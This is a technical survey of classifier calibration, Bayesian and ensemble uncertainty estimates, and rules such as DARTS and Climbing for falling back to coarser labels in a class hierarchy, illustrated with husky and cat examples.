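Suppose a classifier sees 100 photographs and gives each one a probability of 0.6 for husky, 0.3 for malamute and 0.1 for tabby cat. Of these, 60 show huskies, 10 show malamutes and 30 show tabbies. The top answer, "husky", has a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. The summed probability of "dog" is 0.9, but only 70 photographs show dogs. A threshold of 0.85 would seem to limit errors to 15, but the system answers "dog" every time and is wrong on 30 photographs.

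Temperature scaling cannot solve this. Lowering "dog" to 0.7 takes a temperature of about 10, at which the probability of "husky" is only 0.36.

A stricter requirement is to calibrate each leaf separately, so that among inputs given a probability of 0.3 for malamute, 30% are malamutes. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls this classwise calibration. It would rule out the example above, but it does not guarantee that the sums are right. In the next example, four kinds of photograph occur equally often. Each cell gives the predicted probability, followed by the true share.

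| Kind of photograph | Husky | Malamute | Tabby | Siamese | Dog (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

Every leaf is calibrated, but "dog" is not. The model gives "husky" a probability of 0.4 on two kinds of photograph. Huskies make up 30% of the first kind and 50% of the second, which averages to 40%. Each breed's errors cancel across different photographs, but on the first kind the husky and malamute errors add up, so only 60% of the animals are dogs when the summed probability of "dog" is 0.8.

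*On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) defines subset calibration, which requires the summed probability of any set of classes to match how often the true class belongs to that set. Falling back to coarser predictions requires this match only for the sets in the class hierarchy. A developer can check each of these sets on labelled examples by comparing its summed probability with how often the true class belongs to it.

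Small errors in leaf probabilities can add up in large branches. If a branch has 100 leaves and the probability of each is too high by 0.002, the branch's probability is too high by 0.2. Goren and colleagues therefore apply temperature scaling to the leaf probabilities before adding them up, and they report better calibration of the answers after fallback.

Calibration also matters more for fallback than for abstention. When a system can only answer or abstain, raising the threshold can make up for confidence that is uniformly too high. Fallback compares the model's confidence in different answers to the same question. In the earlier date example, the year was the better answer because the full date was only 0.67 times as likely to be right, below the required 0.77. An overconfident model might estimate 0.85 for the full date and 0.95 for the year. The ratio would then be 0.89, and the model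 would give the full date.

### What audits found on familiar data

Neural networks' calibration became a prominent concern in 2017, when Guo and colleagues published *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that the image classifiers of the time were systematically overconfident and proposed temperature scaling as a remedy. They attributed the overconfidence to developers training networks for accuracy past the point where the probabilities stopped improving. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) contrasts their findings with the work of Minderer and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that then-current networks were calibrated.

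Later audits show no single trend. Among the 523 classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested, calibration error had almost no overall correlation with accuracy or model size, although it often rose or fell steadily within a family of similar designs. Models with better ranking tended to have lower calibration error, but the relationship was loose, with a rank correlation of −0.44 between AUROC and ECE. It also varied by family. The correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNet models but +0.76 among 28 XCiT models, where better ranking tended to accompany worse calibration.

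The classifier with the best confidence ranking in the audit was a large vision transformer, with an AUROC of 0.885. The best-calibrated vision transformer was much smaller, with an ECE of 0.0054. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another network's outputs, usually improved both measures, even when the imitated network was much worse.

By 2025, some of the most accurate image classifiers were underconfident, unlike the overconfident classifiers of 2017. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six classifiers on ImageNet and found that the three newer designs were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the transformer. Without it, a system built on ConvNeXt would fall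 back more often than necessary and lose detail, which is usually less harmful than giving wrong answers.

These results may not carry over to specialized images. On four medical datasets, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than transformers. Temperature scaling worked about as well on skin images as on ImageNet, but it helped less with breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammography and satellite imagery. The models that started from large pretrained ones were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and changed data.

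Most of these audits measured only the calibration of the top class, averaged over a whole test set. A low ECE on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that the summed probabilities for coarser classes such as "dog" or "mammal" are calibrated. The average can also hide groups of inputs on which confidence is far from accuracy. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) describes a method that searches for such groups. The method found much larger gaps between confidence and accuracy in real results than in shuffled data, where any gaps would be due to chance.

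Some other kinds of model are still overconfident. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that all eight language models tested on MMMU-Pro, which combines images and text, overstated their accuracy on average. The gap ranged from 10 percentage points for the best calibrated model to almost 60 for the worst.

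## Confidence from Bayesian models and ensembles

Training a neural network produces one set of weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Many other sets would have fitted the training examples about as well, and they can give different answers for a new photograph. Temperature scaling adjusts the output of a single network, so it cannot detect these differences. Bayesian methods and ensembles collect predictions from several networks, or from several variants of one. The average of these predictions can replace the softmax output in a fallback rule. How much they disagree is a second score, which researchers often treat as a measure of what the model has not learned.

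### Averaging over many sets of weights

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over all possible weight settings. The developer first chooses a prior p(w), which gives the probability of each setting w before training. Bayes' rule then updates it with the training data D:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

Here p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training labels, and p(D) is the average of that quantity over the prior. The result, p(w | D), is the posterior. To predict the class y of a new input x, the model averages over the posterior:

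p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. Suppose there are only three possible settings, A, B and C, all equally probable beforehand. If they give the training labels probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, their posterior probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. On a new photograph, A gives "husky" a probability of 0.9, B gives it 0.5 and C gives it 0.1. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.70. Ordinary training would keep only A and report 0.9.

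Real networks have far too many settings for this calculation. Ten weights with ten possible values each already allow ten billion settings, and ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, has about 11 million weights. Practical methods therefore draw K settings from a simpler distribution that stands in for the posterior, and average their predictions:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/K) Σ p(y | x, w_k)

The quality of a Bayesian model's uncertainty estimates depends on the prior and on how closely the approximate posterior matches the true one. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, warn that a prior picked for convenience can lead to unreasonable estimates.

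### Four approximations and their costs

A variational network typically gives each weight its own bell curve, and training adjusts the curve's mean and spread. The objective rewards curves that fit the labels and penalizes curves that differ greatly from the prior, which brings them as close to the posterior as such a simple form allows. To make a prediction, the system draws a value from every curve and runs the network, repeats this several times, and averages the outputs. Separate curves cannot represent dependence between weights, such as two weights that tend to be large or small together.

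Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Developers normally leave every unit on during prediction. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at random, runs the network several times on the same photograph, and averages the varying outputs. Gal and Ghahramani interpreted this as approximate Bayesian inference in 2016. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt that interpretation when the developer fixes the dropout rate in advance, because any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data. They find it more plausible to interpret dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights.

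The Laplace approximation starts with a network trained in the usual way. It measures how sharply the posterior falls as the weights move away from their trained values, and fits a bell-shaped distribution with that curvature. Weights that the data determine closely get a narrow spread. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) defines the distribution as centred on the most probable weights, with an inverse covariance equal to the negative matrix of second derivatives of the log posterior at that point. For 11 million weights, this matrix would have more than 100 trillion entries. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), which compares 19 methods, uses a common shortcut and applies Laplace only to the last layer.

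A deep ensemble needs no new mathematics:

1. Create M copies of a network, each with different random starting weights.
2. Train each copy separately on the full training set, in a different random order.
3. Average the M sets of class probabilities for each new input.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks as a default. They also tried bagging, an older practice that trains each network on its own random resample of the data, but it made the results worse. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

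| Method | Training | What it stores | Runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational network | One run with a modified objective | A mean and a spread for each weight | One per draw |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One ordinary run | One set of weights | One per random selection, often 30 to 50 |
| Laplace, last layer only | One ordinary run, then a curvature calculation | One set of weights and the curvature | About one, since only the last layer varies |
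| Deep ensemble | M ordinary runs | M sets of weights | M |

Deep ensembles need the most compute to train and the most space to store, but *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes them as the accepted state of the art for large models on which variational methods are not feasible. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes that an ensemble of five networks improves considerably on a single network and that going beyond ten adds little.

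Several kinds of ensemble reduce computation by sharing work between their members. The "shallow ensemble" in the comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues has one shared body and several output layers. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists batch, masked and packed ensembles, whose developers describe their uncertainty estimates as comparable to those of full ensembles. Rabanser combines predictions from copies saved at different points in a single training run, which avoids training several networks. Training several copies of a large language model usually takes too much computation, so developers usually sample repeated answers from one model.

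### In what sense an ensemble is Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian networks. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate settings is the true one and shifts weight towards the best candidate as evidence accumulates. In the husky example, a second batch of equally informative data would raise A's posterior probability from 0.6 to 0.78. An ensemble of A, B and C would still give each a third of the weight, however much data arrived. Equal weights can help when no candidate is true, because a combination of flawed models may predict better than any one of them.

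Good weight settings tend to lie in many separate regions, called modes, and a network ends up in one of them depending on where its training started. Laplace and most variational methods describe a single mode, while the members of an ensemble usually reach several. Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, conclude that deep ensembles are not equivalent to Bayesian networks but are arguably closer to exact Bayesian averaging than single-mode methods. They also found that ensembles whose members had varied designs were more accurate and better calibrated across their tests than ensembles with a fixed design. In a comparison of two 30-member ensembles, a measure of disagreement between members was 94.6% with varied designs and 76.7% with a fixed one.

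For linear models, the conditions under which an ensemble has the right spread are known exactly. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, considers a model with more weights than training examples and no noise in the labels. Many weight settings then fit the data perfectly, and training moves each member to the nearest of them. At a new input x, the two variances are:

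ensemble variance = α² ‖Px‖²

posterior variance = τ² ‖Px‖²

Here α is the spread of the random starting weights, τ is the spread of the prior, and Px is the part of x that the training examples leave undetermined. The variances match only when α equals τ, so that the starting weights are drawn from the prior. In practice, developers choose α to make training work. Doubling α quadruples the ensemble's variance, even though the data are just as informative.

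### Splitting total uncertainty in two

The standard way to separate disagreement from other uncertainty uses entropy, the average number of bits needed to learn the outcome:

H(p) = −Σ p(k) log2 p(k), summed over classes k.

Let p_m(k) be the probability that member m gives to class k, and let p̄(k) be the average over M members. The entropy of the average is

H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_m(k) log2 p̄(k).

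Replacing log2 p̄(k) with log2 p_m(k) − log2 [p_m(k) / p̄(k)] splits this into two sums:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_m(k) log2 [p_m(k) / p̄(k)].

The sum on the left is the expected entropy, which is the average uncertainty of the members' individual predictions. The sum on the right is the mutual information between the class and the choice of member. It measures how much knowing which member to believe would reduce uncertainty about the class, and it is zero only when all members give identical probabilities. Researchers usually interpret expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities, and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, which more data or a better model could remove.

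The split separates two cases that look the same after averaging:

| Pair of members | Their probabilities | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided pair | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Opposed pair | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

A fallback rule that uses only the average probability treats both pairs alike. This is correct for choosing an answer immediately, as long as the average is reliable. In the earlier date example, expected utility increases linearly with the probability of being right, so averaging the members' expected utilities gives the same result as using their average probability.

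The difference affects what to do next. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, contrast an unfamiliar object in plain view with one hidden by something else. A person or a better model may be able to name the unfamiliar object, while the hidden one requires a new picture. Mutual information should be high for the unfamiliar object and expected entropy for the hidden one. Telling the two cases apart would show whether falling back to "animal" is the best available answer or whether an expert could supply the species.

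### Disagreement within a class hierarchy

Ensemble members that disagree about a dog's breed often still agree that it is a dog. In the invented example below, each of two ensembles has two members that assign a probability of 0.9 to different animals.

| | Husky | Malamute | Tabby cat | Dog (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Breed dispute:** member 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| member 2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
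| average | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| **Species dispute:** member 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| member 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| average | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.525 |

With a threshold of 0.9, every member would name a specific animal on its own, but neither ensemble does so after averaging. When the members disagree about breed, the average probability of "dog" is 0.95, so the system answers "dog". When they disagree about species, it is only 0.525, so the system falls back to a category that also includes cats.

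Mutual information shows the same pattern. It is 0.67 bits at the most specific level in both ensembles. At the level of dog or cat, it drops to zero for the ensemble whose members disagree about breed, but only to 0.62 bits for the one whose members disagree about species. Merging classes can never increase it, because two members that agree on the probability of every leaf must also agree on every sum of those probabilities.

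Averaging the members' "dog" probabilities gives the same result as summing the averaged breed probabilities, so a developer can use an ensemble with any fallback rule that accepts class probabilities. Averaging does not help when all members share an error. If both members had given 0.9 to "tabby cat" for a photo of a husky, the ensemble would have answered "tabby cat" at the same threshold.

### When disagreement shrinks instead of growing

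If mutual information measures a model's ignorance, it should fall as the training set grows and rise with the number of weights, since a larger network can fit the same examples in more ways. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) tested both expectations in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*. They varied network size and training set size for ten-member ensembles and for dropout networks run 30 times per image, using handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

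On the digits, disagreement fell with more data, as it should, but it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was low among the largest networks trained on the fewest examples, where it should have been highest. Fellaji and Pennerath named this region the epistemic uncertainty hole. Failed training does not explain it, because the larger networks were relatively more accurate for a given training set. In the hole, disagreement was even lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

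In a separate test of an ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks trained on large training sets, the networks disagreed more on images the ensemble got wrong. With small training sets, they disagreed about as much on right answers as on wrong ones, so their disagreement could not have indicated when to give a coarser answer.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that a wide network already averages many internal predictions. This averaging could hide disagreement. Suppose an ensemble has four networks, two that predict (1, 0) and two that predict (0, 1). Their mutual information is 1 bit. If each network of the first kind is paired with one of the second, and each pair's average is treated as a single member, both pairs predict (0.5, 0.5). Mutual information is then zero, and the same uncertainty appears as expected entropy. Each wide network in an ensemble would resemble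 one of these pairs.

Kirsch tested the idea by searching inside one wide digit classifier for ten smaller networks that differed as much as possible while still classifying well. Their disagreement nearly matched that of a separately trained ensemble. Kirsch says this is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. The loss of disagreement may also matter less than it seems. In the four-network example, the overall average stays at (0.5, 0.5), so a fallback rule that uses the average would behave as before. In Kirsch's digit experiments, wider networks disagreed less but became slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing, so the drop in disagreement did not damage the ranking. On CIFAR-10, however, Fellaji and Pennerath found that the ranking also got worse.

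Young argues that disagreement depends on the training procedure rather than on the missing knowledge. In the simplest version of the argument, inputs come from two places. All the training examples come from the first, where labels are coin flips. At the second, every label equals the same hidden bit, and the training data contain no information about it. A question about the second place therefore carries one bit of epistemic uncertainty. More examples from the first place would never reduce that uncertainty, but a single label from the second would remove it.

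Young then trained eight-member ensembles on a noisy version of this problem, in which the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because all members had learned to hedge in the same way. Their probabilities were correct, so a calibration test would not have revealed a problem. The result applies to models trained on many datasets from one source until they converge on the best prediction. For an ensemble trained on one fixed dataset, Young relies on the linear case, where the spread of the starting weights determines the amount of disagreement.

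Jain and Bates reach a more favourable conclusion. They start from the bootstrap, which retrains a model many times on randomly reweighted copies of the data. With enough data and a model capable of representing the truth, disagreement among the retrained models approaches the Bayesian mutual information. They then divide this disagreement into a part due to the data and a part due to random starts and shuffling, which are the only things a deep ensemble varies.

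On four classification tasks, the part due to training randomness was larger than the part due to data. The data part was 11% as large on CIFAR-10, 30% on ImageNet, 37% on news articles and 66% on a set of 900 skin images. Deep ensembles captured 84% to 98% of the training part and ranked inputs in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.94.

These results explain what an ensemble measures, but they do not fully answer Young. The proof assumes that the data determine a single best set of weights and that training finds it. Random starts would then make no difference, so the theorem does not directly cover the variation they cause, which was the largest component in the experiments. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumptions can look tenuous for deep networks. The component due to the data was larger for the skin images than for the other three datasets. The skin dataset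 was the smallest of the four, which is where a measure of ignorance would be most useful.

### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty separate

Even if disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty (what the model has not learned), it may also reflect aleatoric uncertainty (ambiguity in the image). *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) found that estimates of the two interact, although the aleatoric estimate should not depend on the model. Mucsányi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the two estimates for the 12 methods that provide both. It was at least 0.78 for all 12 on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for 11 of them on CIFAR-10.

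De Jong and colleagues object that a correlation alone does not show failure, because good estimates of both kinds of uncertainty should rise together if ambiguous images are also rare in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and estimated that such overlap accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 when they paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with a separate measure of how far an image lies from the training data.

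De Jong and colleagues changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. Shrinking the training set should raise only the epistemic estimate, and randomly swapping labels should raise only the aleatoric one. In a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate responded as expected to both changes. Its correlation with the error rate was 0.97 when the amount of data changed and close to zero (0.015 in absolute value) when the label noise changed. The aleatoric estimate followed the label noise almost perfectly, but it failed the training-set test because it also had a correlation of 0.95 in absolute value with the errors caused by a shortage of data.

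Much of this success disappeared when De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on CIFAR-10 from the same pretrained weights. The networks disagreed very little, and each uncertainty estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the kind of uncertainty it was meant to exclude. Sharing starting weights removes most of the randomness that makes ensemble members differ. This is a practical problem because many developers now start from a pretrained network.

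The formula itself causes some of the mixing. Total entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, so an image with the maximum expected entropy must have zero mutual information. If both members of the undecided pair give (0.5, 0.5) because they have never seen anything like the image, the formula counts their ignorance as aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, reports that mutual information can underestimate epistemic uncertainty when there are many classes, and describes an alternative that averages the divergence between every pair of members. The alternative did worse in the ImageNet test by de Jong and colleagues, where its correlation with label noise was 0.69, against 0.015 for mutual information.

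### One larger network instead of several

Ensembles are usually more accurate than their members, but so are larger networks. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether an ensemble offers anything that a larger network of equal accuracy does not. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer set of similar photographs.

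The ensemble and the wider network also tended to help on the same images. For each image, Abe and colleagues calculated how much each approach improved on a single ResNet-18. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the newer one.

Disagreement is closely tied to this improvement. With the version of the Brier score that adds up squared errors over all classes,

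ensemble's score = average score of its members − variance among them.

For the opposed pair, one member scores 0 and the other scores 2, so their average is 1. The variance is 0.5, and the ensemble's score is 0.5. High variance therefore marks the images on which averaging helps most. According to Abe and colleagues, a larger network would also help on these images. They found no sign that variance provides additional evidence that an image is unfamiliar. Among images on which the individual members were equally unsure, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar data.

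Abe and colleagues still call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, and they note that training a single network to perform as well is not always straightforward. *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (2020) found that, when the memory budget is large enough, dividing it among several independent networks gives better results than using it all for one. If Kirsch's hypothesis is right, the two options differ less, because a wide network is already a kind of ensemble. The comparison by Abe and colleagues covers accuracy and uncertainty scores for image classifiers of modest size, but not fallback. It leaves open whether a larger network and an ensemble with equal accuracy also give equally good probabilities for coarser labels such as "dog" or "mammal".

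### Ensembles and the choice between fine and coarse labels

Research on ensembles has developed largely separately from research on class hierarchies. Goren and colleagues, for example, add up the softmax probabilities of a single classifier. Kilicdere, Manchingal and Cuzzolin write in *A Neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026) that models of epistemic uncertainty have so far ignored the hierarchical structure of labels. However, the Heidelberg tumour classifier does use an older kind of ensemble, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its developers recalibrate the combined scores before adding them up by family.

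Kilicdere and colleagues use neither an ensemble nor a distribution over weights. Their network can assign belief to a set of classes, such as "maple or oak", without dividing it between them. The method works as follows:

1. Group the training images by visual similarity, and turn the classes found in each group into a candidate set. Every single class is also a candidate.
2. Train the network to give high belief to all candidate sets that contain the true class.
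3. Subtract the belief that smaller sets already account for, which leaves the amount that belongs to each set alone.
4. Convert these amounts to ordinary probabilities by dividing each set's share equally among its classes.

If "maple" has 0.3, "oak" has 0.2 and "maple or oak" has 0.5, splitting the 0.5 evenly gives final probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The 0.5 means the network could not tell the two apart. Both are trees, so all of it counts toward "tree" at the next level up, much as when ensemble members disagree about the breed.

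On iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, accuracy on the finer labels rose from 79.0% with a softmax baseline to as much as 85.1%, and expected calibration error fell from 0.034 to about 0.009. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed at about 86%. The fine and coarse predictions agreed in more than 97% of cases on both datasets. These figures measure the quality of predictions at two fixed levels, so they do not show whether the belief assigned to sets would choose between the levels better than summed softmax probabilities.

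Tests of error detection suggest that Bayesian methods and ensembles may have only a small advantage on familiar images. In the ImageNet comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues, most methods, including deep ensembles and dropout, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC within 0.014 of an ordinary network's. Two methods that train a network to output a distribution over class probabilities did clearly better, but they were less accurate, and they no longer led when the researchers measured accuracy under abstention. These tests scored only the most specific class. Averaging might help more with fallback, because it can lower the probability of one breed without changing the probability of "dog". Researchers could test this by applying the same fallback rule to a single network, an ensemble and a larger network of equal accuracy, then comparing their error rates at the same share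 of information kept.

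## Rules that choose a level in a class hierarchy

Once a classifier has a probability for every category in a hierarchy, it needs a rule for choosing which one to report. Different rules can produce different answers from the same probabilities, such as "animal" or "cat". Most rules use an existing classifier's outputs, so a developer can add or replace one without retraining the network.

### DARTS puts a price on errors

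Deng and colleagues designed DARTS (Dual Accuracy Reward Trade-off Search) in 2012 to give the most informative answers that still meet an accuracy target, such as 90%. Each category v has a reward r_v, usually its information gain in bits. DARTS reports the category with the largest value of

(r_v + λ) × p(v | x),

where λ is a single number used for every image. The expression equals r_v p − λ(1 − p) + λ, and the last term is the same for every category. DARTS therefore acts as if a right answer earned r_v bits and a wrong one cost λ bits.

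Suppose a classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.40 for husky, 0.35 for malamute, 0.15 for wolf and 0.10 for cat. The hierarchy places husky and malamute under "dog", dog and wolf under "canine", and canine and cat under "animal", the root. The table shows the value of each candidate answer, with the best in bold. Malamute, wolf and cat can never be the best answer, because they have the same reward as "husky" and a lower probability.

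| Answer | Probability | Reward (bits) | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.40 | 2 | **0.80** | 1.20 | 2.00 | 2.80 |
| Dog | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | **1.50** | 3.00 | 4.50 |
| Canine | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 1.27 | **3.07** | 4.87 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | **5.00** |

To find the λ that meets the accuracy target, DARTS proceeds as follows:

1. Add up the leaf probabilities to get a probability for every category.
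2. Answer with λ = 0. If the accuracy on held-out labelled images already meets the target, stop.
3. Otherwise, try a value halfway between 0 and an upper limit. Raise λ if the accuracy is too low and reduce it if the accuracy is higher than necessary, halving the interval each time.

For an accuracy target a, the upper limit on λ is a / (1 − a) times the largest reward. With four leaves, the largest reward is 2, so a target of 90% gives a limit of 9 × 2 = 18. DARTS chooses a category over the root only when the category's probability exceeds λ / (r_v + λ). At the upper limit, this fraction is at least 0.9 for every category, so if the probabilities are accurate, some λ in the interval will meet the target. Deng and colleagues prove that the search finds the best possible tradeoff when the probabilities vary continuously from image to image.

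The plain classifier that Deng and colleagues used in 2012 was right 41.5% of the time on 1,000 ImageNet classes. DARTS with λ = 0 raised accuracy to 70.5% and gave slightly more correct information, 0.423 of the maximum compared with 0.415 for the plain classifier. With a 90% accuracy target, 28% of DARTS's answers were leaves, 55% were intermediate categories and 17% were the root. On a larger set with 7,404 leaf classes, the shares were 19%, 64% and 17%.

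Deng and colleagues also tested DARTS on classes it had never seen. They removed three dog breeds, ambulances and race cars from a set of 57 classes, then showed the system pictures of them. A plain classifier gets every such picture wrong because it cannot output the right label. DARTS often gave a correct broader category. But all five classes had close relatives among the remaining ones, so the test gives little evidence of how DARTS would handle objects unlike anything in the training data.

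### Max-Coverage and Climbing

Most other rules use a confidence threshold instead of a price on errors. Max-Coverage considers every category whose probability reaches the threshold and reports the most specific one. Deng and colleagues tested an early version of it as a baseline. Climbing, which Goren and colleagues introduced, follows a single path:

1. Apply temperature scaling to the classifier's outputs.
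2. Start at the most probable leaf.
3. Move to the parent category until the probability reaches the threshold.

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) uses the same kind of path with one intermediate level, so its classifier can report the most likely class, the group containing that class, or the root.

On the husky photograph above, Max-Coverage and Climbing agree at every threshold. For example, both answer "dog" at 0.7 and "canine" at 0.8. They disagree on another husky photograph, for which the classifier gives 0.40 to husky, 0.05 to malamute, and 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15 to three breeds of cat. These probabilities add up to 0.45 for "dog" and 0.55 for "cat".

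| Threshold | Max-Coverage | Climbing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Husky | Husky |
| 0.42 | Dog | Dog |
| 0.50 | **Cat (wrong)** | Animal |
| 0.60 | Animal | Animal |

Goren and colleagues call a rule monotone in correctness if raising the threshold never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Formally, for any two thresholds θ1 ≤ θ2, if the answer at θ1 is the true leaf or one of its ancestors, then so is the answer at θ2. Climbing has this property because every step leads to a category that contains the previous one. Max-Coverage does not, so a user who raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 to be more cautious can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Both rules are monotone in coverage, which means that a higher threshold never produces a more specific answer.

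Raising λ can also turn a correct DARTS answer into a wrong one. In the five-leaf example, DARTS goes straight from "husky" to "animal" as λ rises. If the hierarchy also contained 27 other animals with zero probability, the rewards would change, and DARTS would answer "husky" at λ = 0, "cat" at λ = 2 and "animal" at λ = 5. "Cat" is wrong for this photograph. The average accuracy of DARTS still cannot fall as λ rises if the probabilities are accurate. Among many photographs with these probabilities, "cat" would be right 55% of the time and "husky" only 40%.

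At a threshold of 0.5, climbing's safeguard therefore withholds an answer that is more likely to be right than wrong, because the climb started in the other branch.

The safeguard also matters less at high thresholds. Two categories that don't overlap cannot both have a probability above 0.5, so at any threshold above 0.5 the categories that pass all lie on one path to the root. Raising the threshold can then only move Max-Coverage up that path, which never makes a right answer wrong. Above 0.5, Climbing gives the same answer as Max-Coverage or a broader one. The thresholds in the deployed systems described earlier (0.6, 0.65 and 0.9) are all in this range.

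The better answer depends on how the user counts errors. Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025), in *To Each Metric Its Decoding*, derive the best rule for several scores, including one that counts the steps along the tree between the answer and the true leaf. Moving down from a category to one of its children shortens this distance by one step if the truth lies under that child and lengthens it by one step if it doesn't. The move therefore reduces the expected distance when the child's probability is above 0.5, so the best answer is the deepest category with a probability above 0.5. For the second photograph, that category is "cat", with an expected distance of 1.9 steps, compared with 2.0 for "animal".

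If each level of depth also adds a penalty of c steps, the best threshold becomes (1 + c) / 2. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore best when the penalty is 0.8 of a step per level. Plaud and colleagues argue that researchers often choose a rule by habit and then judge it by a score that another rule would do better on. In their tests, the choice of rule mattered most when the images were ambiguous, for example after blurring.

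### Comparisons across more than a thousand classifiers

Goren and colleagues applied the rules to 1,115 ImageNet classifiers and to six classifiers trained on iNat21, a collection of photographs of 10,000 species. They compared each rule with plain abstention, using the area under a curve that plots risk against the share of information kept. Climbing improved this area by an average of 14.9% on ImageNet and 23.9% on iNat21, while Max-Coverage improved it by 6.9% and 10.5%, respectively.

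Climbing owes part of that lead to temperature scaling, which the headline comparison applies to Climbing but not to Max-Coverage or plain abstention. An appendix gives the ImageNet results with equal treatment:

| Rule | Improvement, no method scaled | Improvement, all methods scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Max-Coverage | 6.9% | 11.1% |
| Climbing | 8.3% | 12.5% |

Climbing then beats Max-Coverage by 1.4 percentage points in either case, instead of eight. Goren and colleagues suggest that Climbing does better because developers train most networks to pick the right leaf, and Climbing starts from the leaf the network picks. Small errors in the leaf probabilities may also affect Max-Coverage more, since it can choose a large branch in which no single leaf is likely.

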